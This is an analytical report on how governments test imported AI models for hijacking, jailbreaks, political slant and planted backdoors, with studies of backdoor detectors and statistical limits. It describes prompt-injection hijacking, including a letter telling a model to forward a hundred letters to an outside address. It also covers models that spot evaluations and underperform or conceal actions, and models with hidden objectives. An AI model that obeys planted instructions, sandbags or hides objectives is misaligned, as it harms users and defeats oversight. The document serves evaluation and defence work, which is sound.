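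The government would also have to review the design itself. Laboratories that certify security chips do some of this, using design documents from the maker. But tests would be unlikely to activate a Trojan with a well-chosen trigger, and a reviewer would have to recognise it among hundreds of thousands of cells.

### The server chips that nobody has produced

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted chips hardly bigger than a grain of rice on circuit boards for servers sold by Supermicro, an American company. According to the report, the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An investigations firm that Supermicro hired tested a sample of boards and found no malicious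 hardware. Bloomberg stood by its story and published a longer version in 2021.

Nobody has publicly produced one of the implanted chips. After eight years, this counts heavily against the story but does not disprove it. The clean boards could not rule out implants on other boards meant for selected victims. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, so proving the claim would require a board that others could examine. The allegation still affected the policy debate. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) mentioned it as a reason for the recent attention to secure chips.

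### What a copy can and cannot replace

The finance ministry can examine its imported AI model without most of these difficulties. Comparing two files by their hashes covers every weight, takes minutes, damages nothing and avoids false alarms from dust. The ministry can also give a laboratory an exact copy to retrain, take apart or ruin, while still using its own. Whatever the laboratory learns about the copy's weights also holds for the ministry's, so nobody has to generalize from a sample. The foreign ministry uses a hosted model, which puts it closer to a chip buyer's position, because the supplier could show examiners one version and run another for customers.

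Checking the contents is much easier for a chip inspector than for someone examining an AI model's file. Puschner and colleagues could identify a wrong cell among 1.4 million because the layout specified which type belonged in each position. An AI model has no such layout, and even its developer can't say what any one weight should be. Without a clean version for comparison, an examiner's most practical option is to run the model and judge what it does.

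## How governments test the behaviour of AI models

Governments have so far examined imported AI models mainly with behavioural tests, in which an examiner gives a model inputs and scores its outputs. Many of the published tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for NIST, the American standards agency. According to NIST, CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

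### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its free R1 model in January 2025, and downloads of its models rose by nearly 1,000 percent over the following months. That July, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence, including possible backdoors.

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published results for the DeepSeek models R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. It ran DeepSeek's weights on local computers rather than using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to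 Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost all of the thirteen benchmarks that measured performance. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 percent less on average.

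The security tests are more useful to a ministry deciding whether to trust a model. One of them measured agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can act through tools such as e-mail or a web browser. CAISI describes hijacking as an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in data that the agent is likely to read. For example, a taxpayer's letter might contain a line telling the finance ministry's model to forward the previous hundred letters to an outside address. The attack succeeds if the model can send e-mail and follows the instruction.

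To test for this, an examiner builds a simulated workplace. CAISI had earlier used AgentDojo, a public test from ETH Zurich that imitates an office, a travel service, a chat system and a bank. The examiner gives the agent an ordinary task and simulated tools, hides malicious instructions in the data, and uses a program to record whether the agent carries them out. In the DeepSeek evaluation, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords, all inside the simulation. To judge its risk, a ministry needs the underlying rates as well as the ratio, because 12 times 0.1 percent is only 1.2 percent, while 12 times 5 percent is 60 percent.

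In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and phrases a request so that the model gives help it was trained to refuse. With one common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Jailbreaks are mainly a risk for services open to the public. They matter much less to a finance ministry where only officials use the model, but the hijacking result would concern that ministry as soon as it connected the model to its e-mail.

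CAISI also tested the models for slant by asking politically sensitive questions and checking the answers against positions of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models.

CAISI itself stated some of the evaluation's limits. It compared the cost of V3.1 with that of a smaller American model but acknowledged that the two models were not directly equivalent, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. In a later report, CAISI warned that tests run through a developer's online service could give different results from tests of downloaded weights, especially for security. The evaluation's results therefore apply more directly to the finance ministry's local copy than to a version the foreign ministry might rent from DeepSeek.

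### How the later tests changed

CAISI has tested at least five more Chinese models or versions since then, one of them jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Model | Results published | What the testers measured |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capability, political narratives in four languages, adoption |
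| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards against misuse |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber capability, with a brief finding on safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Cyber capability |

Kimi K2 Thinking is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI found it only modestly more capable than DeepSeek V3.1. The results of the political test varied by language. For each question, CAISI measured what share of a list of party talking points the model's answer agreed with. The average was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A buyer who tested the model only in English would have missed most of the slant. CAISI had expanded its question set since its September report, so the scores in the two reports cannot be compared.

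CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It used a method from school examinations that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). The model has an even chance when θ equals δ, and a better chance when θ is higher. Fitting this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks places all the models on one scale, even if some were not tested on every benchmark.

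DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. CAISI got a lower estimate partly because it used tasks for which DeepSeek had not reported results, including some that had never been public. A developer can choose benchmarks that suit its model, and public questions may have been in the model's training data.

CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), covered an open-weight model from Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai. It describes a more demanding hijacking test than AgentDojo. CAISI hid 31 public attacks in e-mails, calendar entries and documents, with four different malicious tasks for the agent to carry out. It first used a separate set of scenarios to find the attack that worked best against each model, as a real attacker might, and then measured how often that attack succeeded. It never succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI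 then had an automated system write new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand these for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the closed American ones.

In CAISI's tests of its safeguards against misuse, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), probably because none of these tasks was openly malicious. CAISI added that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals entirely, so the test figures are only a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

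The GLM-5.2 results came less than a year after the DeepSeek results. A government that concluded in 2025 that Chinese models were easy to hijack would have been wrong about GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, came out on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The two institutes could run only some of their tests because of the way the model was hosted. One test was a simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a company network that no one was defending. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

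By September, Zhipu had released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, also reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their own tests.

The American tests therefore now focus less on how well a Chinese model would serve its user and more on how much it would help an attacker. That is a reasonable concern for a government, but the finance ministry has a different one. Criminals can download GLM-5.3 whether or not the ministry does, and the ministry cannot tell from a high hacking score whether its own copy will summarise letters honestly.

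None of the published results up to Kimi K3 includes a search for backdoors, although the Action Plan had raised the possibility of them. The work on GLM-5.3 concerned cyber capability. A hijacking test measures how a model responds to instructions that the examiner has hidden in the data, so it would reveal a trigger planted in the weights only by luck. The comparison of Kimi's answers in four languages comes closer to a backdoor search, because it looks for behaviour that depends on the circumstances. The security company CrowdStrike did the same when it checked whether politically sensitive words in a request made the code DeepSeek wrote less secure.

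### Tests by a rival government

When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The same announcement gave CAISI a role in advancing American leadership in AI. A country like Singapore, which has to choose between American and Chinese models, has reason to be careful with a comparison from a government that openly favours one side. CAISI's choice of what to test is also open to question, because it scored models on their agreement with Chinese government positions, but these reports contain no score for agreement with American government positions.

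The main reply is that others can repeat the tests, since the weights and many of the benchmarks are public. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute did this with GLM-5.3 in October 2026. It used ExploitBench, a public benchmark that CAISI also uses. The model receives 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and tries to build an exploit for each. A program runs each exploit and awards up to 16 points for the result.

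In the institute's first attempt, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points and its predecessor 2.80. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings, which mostly concerned whether the model received its earlier reasoning at each new step. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points and its predecessor 3.37.

Zhipu, the developer, gave GLM-5.3 a score of about 8.70, and CAISI gave it a higher one, about 9.8. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and the Japanese institute generally made only one, so some difference between their scores was to be expected. For GLM-5.2, the Japanese result corresponds to 21.0 percent of the available points and CAISI's July report gives 21.4 percent. These results are good evidence that CAISI did not mark Chinese models down on this benchmark.

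CAISI has also taken some precautions against bias. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that did not suit Lutnick's argument.

But Japan's first score shows that a repeated test can mislead. An incorrect setting made a very capable model look almost harmless, and the institute noticed partly because others had already reported that the model was good at the task. A laboratory that tests an unfamiliar model first may have no such reports to compare with.

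Repetition is also possible only for public benchmarks, and CAISI keeps its newer hijacking test and its questions on misuse private. This is reasonable, because a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, which planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code remembered from training had helped the model. In a separate test, Irregular forbade the model to output remembered code, but it repeatedly did so. An examiner therefore has to choose between a test that outsiders can repeat and one whose answers the model has not seen. Sharing private tests with another government's institute is a partial solution, but sharing them with Britain's would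 do little to reassure a sceptic in Beijing.

### Europe's tests of Chinese and American models

The European Union imports most of its strongest models from the two countries, so it has less reason to favour either. In October 2026, officials confirmed that ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre were testing Chinese open-weight models.

The Research Centre's study also covers leading American and European models. According to Stanciuc, it aims to find out what the models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry. Safety and security are not its main focus, and the Commission does not plan to use the Chinese models in its daily work. The study is therefore background research for policy, and even good results for every model would not amount to an approval. ENISA is testing only a couple of Chinese models, and it already has access to advanced models from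 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The two bodies are also building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where energy companies, banks and hospitals can try AI tools on mock networks. It could show how a model behaves when connected to the kind of equipment an organisation uses, which general benchmarks don't measure. The officials gave no results from the tests.

### China's filing system

Unlike the United States and the EU, China sets numerical pass marks. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules apply to services inside China, so a company that only publishes weights for foreigners to download does not need to file.

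The detailed requirements come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It published them in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in services where errors are dangerous. The company then prepares questions and tests its service as follows:

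- It writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and puts a random sample of at least 1,000 to the service. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the service should refuse. In a sample of at least 300, the service must refuse at least 95 percent.
- It writes at least 500 questions that sound sensitive but deserve an answer, for example about Chinese history or culture. In a sample of at least 300, the service may refuse no more than 5 percent.

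The third test is sensible because a service could otherwise pass the second by refusing everything. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration reviews the documents and tests the service with its own questions, and the national office makes the final decision.

A pass allows the company to launch its service in China. It is evidence that the service, with its filters running, mostly avoided forbidden content on the day of the test. A foreign ministry that downloads the weights does not get those filters, and the pass marks do not measure whether an outsider can hijack the model. An answer about Taiwan that satisfies a Chinese assessor may even count against the model abroad, because CAISI can score it as a misleading narrative.

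Foreign buyers rarely see test results from the developers either. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results that it could match to the particular model for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of these had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The companies may have tested these models privately, and any service that went through the filing system must have had some assessment, but buyers abroad cannot rely on unpublished results.

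An institute under China's industry ministry announced in July 2026 that it would build a new safety benchmark because current frameworks did not meet the need (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will cover robustness and privacy as well as content, and will include attempts to jailbreak the model.

### Ten thousand tests without a failure

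Suppose a laboratory sets a much stricter requirement than the Chinese one. It gives the finance ministry's model 10,000 letters to summarise, and every summary is acceptable. If the tests are independent, the laboratory can say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is no more than about 3 in 10,000 (the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure). A model that failed more often would have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect result.

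If people use the model a million times a day, 3 failures in 10,000 would mean 300 failures daily. The true number may be much lower, possibly zero, but the test cannot rule out 300. To bring that limit down to one failure a day, the laboratory would need to run about three million tests without a failure. Three hundred failures a day may be tolerable if each is a poor summary that an official reads and corrects, but not if each sends a taxpayer's file to a stranger.

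Even this limit depends on the tests being independent. Laboratories often produce large test sets by varying the names, dates and wording in a smaller number of examples. If the 10,000 letters are 100 letters in 100 versions each, and the model treats all versions of a letter alike, the laboratory has learned about as much as from 100 tests. The limit is then about 3 percent, or 30,000 failures a day.

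The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If 1 percent of the ministry's million daily letters are in a minority language that the laboratory left out, the test gives no guarantee about those 10,000 letters. The model could fail on all of them despite having legitimately passed the test. Deliberate attacks are a more extreme case. GLM-5.2's perfect score against 31 public attacks was a real achievement, but it did not establish how the model would do against other attacks.

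The same arithmetic shows that passing the Chinese test guarantees little. A service that barely passes, with 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions, could have a true failure rate of almost 12 percent on such questions. The questions are deliberately difficult, however, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer failures.

### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in the laboratory as it does in real use. Growing evidence suggests that this may not be true. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

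A test is less reliable if the model recognises it and changes its behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI models were less likely to take forbidden secret actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. The Chinese standards committee TC260 also lists this problem among the challenges to the validity of safety evaluations. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that noticed they were in a test environment and then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, in order to get a more favourable result.

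Suppose the model recognises a share *r* of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The laboratory then learns about ordinary behaviour only from the remaining tests, so running 10,000 tests gives it only as much information as 10,000 × (1 − *r*) unrecognised ones. If the model recognises nine tests in ten, the upper limit rises from 3 failures in 10,000 to 30 in 10,000, or from 300 a day to 3,000. If it recognises every test, the results set no upper limit. The laboratory cannot simply correct for this, because it does not know *r*. More tests of the same kind help only if the model fails to recognise some of them.

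A model looks safer when it does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points in Japan, apparently because of the laboratory's settings, but a model that deliberately held back could have got the same score. The Japanese institute cautioned that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that the model lacks it.

In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) write that they know of no evaluation that can guarantee a model's reliability, though some can detect unreliability. They compare testing to a background check, in which an investigator looks for reasons to reject a candidate. For a model, these reasons include deliberate underperformance, sabotage, lying and attempts to disable oversight. They recommend that agencies decide beforehand which results they will accept, and then repeat the tests in realistic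 conditions, starting with unclassified information and work in which a mistake would do little damage.

The finance ministry is well placed to follow this advice. It can keep a random sample of the letters it receives, run them through its local copy again, and have officials check the summaries. The model would have few cues to distinguish these letters from ordinary work, and the sample would include unusual cases in roughly the proportion they occur. The foreign ministry would find this harder because its supplier can see which account each request comes from and could treat a known examiner differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, reducing their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test.

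Even testing a model on real letters will not expose a planted trigger that has never appeared in the ministry's mail. An examiner has to search for the trigger itself or for its traces in the model's weights.

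## Searching a model for planted behaviour

An examiner searching for a backdoor can look inside the model, go through its training data, or ask questions meant to draw out hidden behaviour. Researchers can't learn much about how well such a search works by trying it on a real import, because nobody knows whether the model has a backdoor. They therefore plant a hidden behaviour in a model themselves and see whether others can find it.

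### An audit with a known answer

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a trial of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One group trained a language model to write whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly, even if the user would not want it. Reward models are programs that grade answers during training, and they can score answers highly for odd reasons. The group invented several such biases, including a bias towards chocolate in recipes, and the language model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. It did not reveal its objective when asked.

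Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong. The three that could study the model's weights and search its training data all succeeded. They looked in the data for documents related to the model's odd behaviour and tried unusual prompts. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break down the activity inside a model into thousands of separate features, many of them linked to a recognisable idea. An examiner can then see which features are active when the model misbehaves. In later experiments, the model revealed more when it wrote the user's side of a conversation than when it answered as the assistant.

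The fourth team, which could only send questions and read the replies, failed. The training data contained documents about the reward models' preferences, so a team that could search the data for one oddity could find an explanation for all of them. A team that saw only replies had to notice several small oddities, such as chocolate where it didn't belong, and guess what they had in common.

The trial used a single model, which had a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model without one. It does show how much auditors' success depends on access. The foreign ministry, which rents its model, has the same kind of access as the fourth team. The finance ministry has the weights but not the training data, a combination none of the four teams had.

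### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It uses several signs that they found in backdoored models:

- The model memorises the examples that planted the backdoor especially well, and often repeats them with the trigger included.
- It processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the request. This is visible in its attention weights, which record how strongly each part of the text influences the others.
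- The trigger makes the output far more predictable, because the model switches from many possible answers to the planted one.
- Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner can succeed with a rough reconstruction.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 settings. It collects the phrases that recur most often and scores them by their effect on the model's attention and output. It then adds each of the ten highest-scoring phrases to the start of 24 ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If a phrase makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

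Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat one hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. When the scanner missed a model, it was usually because the trigger didn't stand out among the leaked phrases or because fragments of the planted reply had pushed it out of the top ten.

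The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology came close to the threshold on one of them. With so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Microsoft says that the scanner cannot examine hosted models, works best when a trigger always produces the same reply, and should be one defence among several. The final step is also limited because the examiner has to decide what to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the similarity of answers in one experiment and counted security flaws in code in the other. A backdoor that made the finance ministry's summaries less favourable to certain taxpayers would need a different measure, which nobody is likely to build unless they already suspect the problem.

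A trigger can also be a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the scanner's first assumption on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The check used a single sampling setting and did not run the whole scanner, but the later steps would have had very little relevant text to use. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a different search method that recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

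### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors in finished models. Research teams submitted detectors as software, and the testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights. It is fast but works best on small models when other models are available for comparison, and it becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computing but did better on larger models.

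The most successful detector for language models, BAIT, reconstructs the planted reply instead of the trigger. Once a backdoored model has begun that reply, each following word tends to be unusually predictable, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every item in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether such a sequence follows. In TrojAI's hidden test, it gave every backdoored model a higher score than every clean one.

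Detectors with perfect scores like this did not always do as well when the test changed. TrojAI had included only language models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time, but less reliable backdoors still matter to a ministry that handles a million requests a day. The testers later collected 12 models with less reliable triggers and ran four detectors that had all scored perfectly before. The results varied widely, and at worst a detector did about as well as guessing. On an earlier set of question-answering models, however, most detectors were nearly as good at finding unreliable backdoors as reliable ones.

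BAIT also did less well on Microsoft's models. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it detected between 43 and 92 percent of the backdoors, depending on the model family, and that it did not finish within 24 hours for one family. They were comparing it with their own scanner, which may have had an advantage on models they had built themselves. The same reservation applies to most results in this field, because a detector usually does best on the kind of backdoor its designers had in mind. An importing government does not know which kind it is looking for.

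TrojAI also found that clean models can behave as if someone had tampered with them. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. One clean image model performed markedly differently on military facilities when the pictures were taken between eight and nine in the morning. Such unplanted, or "natural", trojans led to false alarms throughout the programme.

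*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* extends this argument. A model that answers in Spanish whenever a request begins with "Respond Spanish:" is following a rule much like a backdoor, and it contains countless such rules. A search for any conditional behaviour would therefore constantly raise false alarms, so defenders need to know what the attacker wants. Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample because it recovered triggers without knowing the planted sentence, but it needed a definition of suspicious change.

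Real imports are also much bigger than the models in these tests. TrojAI left out models with more than seven billion weights, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, says that training them reportedly took 20,000 hours of processor time and that entrants received the complete weights. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, another entrant's account, describes long explorations of odd replies, such as sudden German or a claim to be ChatGPT. The entrants had access to the clean original, so they could check that some of these oddities also occur in the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.

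### Reading what changed in the weights

An examiner who trusts an earlier version of a model can subtract that version's weights from the new version's, leaving only what later training changed. The result is still many millions of numbers. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a script to turn them into one page of words, which a language model, GPT-6 Astra, then read.

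The experiment simulates a team that trusts a small code-writing model and receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier. In the backdoored versions, a secret phrase makes the model write code that sends web requests to the wrong address, ending in "invalid" instead of "test". The script calculates which words the change in weights makes the model more likely to write. One backdoored model's page showed that where the model was about to write "test", the change favoured "invalid". None of the 22 clean versions Bulut trained for comparison showed this. GPT-6 Astra also received a short brief stating what the supplier was supposed to change.

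It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, or 85 percent, and correctly described what the backdoor did in each of them. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2 percent. When Bulut altered the brief to say that the team had ordered the change of address, it flagged only one of the 47. Its verdicts therefore depended on a written statement of what the model should do, which ministries rarely have for a general-purpose import.

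Bulut also reports that GPT-6 Astra missed all 12 backdoors that changed one character of an address and all 48 that came in adapters, small add-on files that modify a model without replacing its weights. GPT-6 Astra was not clearly better than a simple script that read the same page. Comparing the old and new models' predictions on six ordinary tasks worked slightly better than reading the weights, exposing 46 of the 47. These models had only 270 million weights, though a small trial with a billion-weight model also went well. Bulut did not test attackers who know the method.

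Even with these error rates, screening many models would be hard. If one in 1,000 imported models had such a backdoor, the reader would raise about 22 false alarms per 1,000 models and have an 85 percent chance of catching the bad one. Only about one flagged model in 27 would be backdoored, so a government would need a slower second examination before it accused anyone.

The same comparison of weights can help while a model is in use. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the main directions in which the weights changed to recognise inputs that activate newly trained behaviour. In its tests, the method caught between 56 and 100 percent of triggered outputs, with false alarms in at most about 1 percent of cases. A ministry could block a suspicious reply without knowing the trigger in advance, but it would still need the weights of the earlier version of the model.

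### A model with no clean ancestor

Bulut's earlier pilot experiments show how much a clean version helps. In these experiments, the language model received the weights themselves and could write programs to analyse them.

| What the reader had | Backdoored models identified | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoored and a clean version side by side (pilot) | 17 of 17 | Does not apply |
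| One model alone (pilot) | 2 of 17 | 0 of 21 |
| A page showing changes from a trusted base model (main study) | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |

The reader chose correctly 17 times out of 17, which guessing would achieve only once in about 131,000 attempts, so it clearly found something in the weights. When given only one model, it often noticed the altered output but did not call it a backdoor because it could not find the trigger. Without a clean version for comparison, it could not tell a planted rule from one of the model's many ordinary behaviours.

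The reader raised no false alarms on the 21 clean models, but it also passed 15 of the 17 backdoored ones, so a pass is weak evidence that a model is clean. An examiner who put the chance of a backdoor at 10 percent before the test should still put it at about 9 percent after a pass. With the page from the main study, a pass would lower the estimate to less than 2 percent, at least for that kind of backdoor.

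Comparing versions is less useful to the finance ministry. Its supplier may publish an earlier stage of the same model, but if the backdoor was already there, both versions would contain it and subtracting one set of weights from the other would not reveal it. An older model that the supplier trained separately would not help either, because its weights do not correspond one to one with the new model's. Comparison works best when a ministry already trusts a model and hires a contractor to adapt it.

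An examiner with a single model can learn more by running it as well as reading its weights. Bulut cites an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could do both on models with 8 to 31 billion weights. Of 114 backdoored models, GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 percent. Of 103 public models that the researchers had not altered, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. But GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it never declared a model clean. Withholding a verdict may have been the honest answer, but a certifier could not issue a certificate on that basis.

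### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Better tools will not make all planted behaviour detectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviour cannot be detected by any efficient test. Auditors have also missed narrow hidden loyalties that researchers had planted in test models.

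Goldwasser and other colleagues addressed the first problem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). They showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor, by never giving the model the suspicious input directly.

Suppose, for example, that the correct answer to an input *x* is *f*(*x*), and that *f* is known to be linear, so that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any *r*. A user who wants *f*(*x*) but fears that *x* contains a trigger can choose *r* at random, ask the model about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtract the second answer from the first. If the inputs are numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, *x* + *r* is as random as *r*, so an attacker cannot make either question more likely to contain the trigger.

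If the model is wrong on at most 1 percent of random inputs, both answers will be right at least 98 percent of the time. The user repeats this with 11 different values of *r* and takes the most common result, which will be wrong less than once in ten million times, whatever the attacker planted at *x*.

The 2024 paper proves results of this type for two situations. If the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, the user can correct the model's answer for each input of interest. If the correct answers are close to a combination of a few simple periodic patterns, the user can remove every backdoor from the model at once, though this takes more computation. Neither method requires the weights, so in principle the foreign ministry could use them on a hosted model.

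The assumptions are demanding because the model must already be right on most ordinary inputs, and the user must know that the correct answers have the required mathematical structure. That structure has to come from the task, because the attacker may have designed the model. Nobody knows of such a structure for summaries, so the finance ministry cannot recover a correct summary by adding a random letter to a taxpayer's letter and subtracting one summary from another. Some tax calculations have the required structure, but the ministry already has ordinary software for those.

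A ministry could imitate this by having a different model reword each letter before the imported one reads it. Rewording might break up a fixed trigger phrase, but a trigger that depends on the letter's topic would still work, and there is no proof that the method is effective. Further training does not reliably remove planted behaviour either. Microsoft cites Anthropic experiments in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove it, and Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem.

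### Insecure code and politically sensitive words

The searches described so far were for backdoors that researchers had planted. CrowdStrike tested the effect of politically sensitive words on a commercial model, DeepSeek-R1. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, CrowdStrike used 50 programming tasks in 121 configurations and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 tests in total. Each result received a score from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

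The prompts differed only in the added context. Lawfare describes some that mentioned a neutral client, such as a financial institution, and others that said the client was run by Uyghurs or by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Without added context, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for a Western open model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that the rate rose to 27.2 percent when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is about eight more flawed programs in every hundred, a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent.

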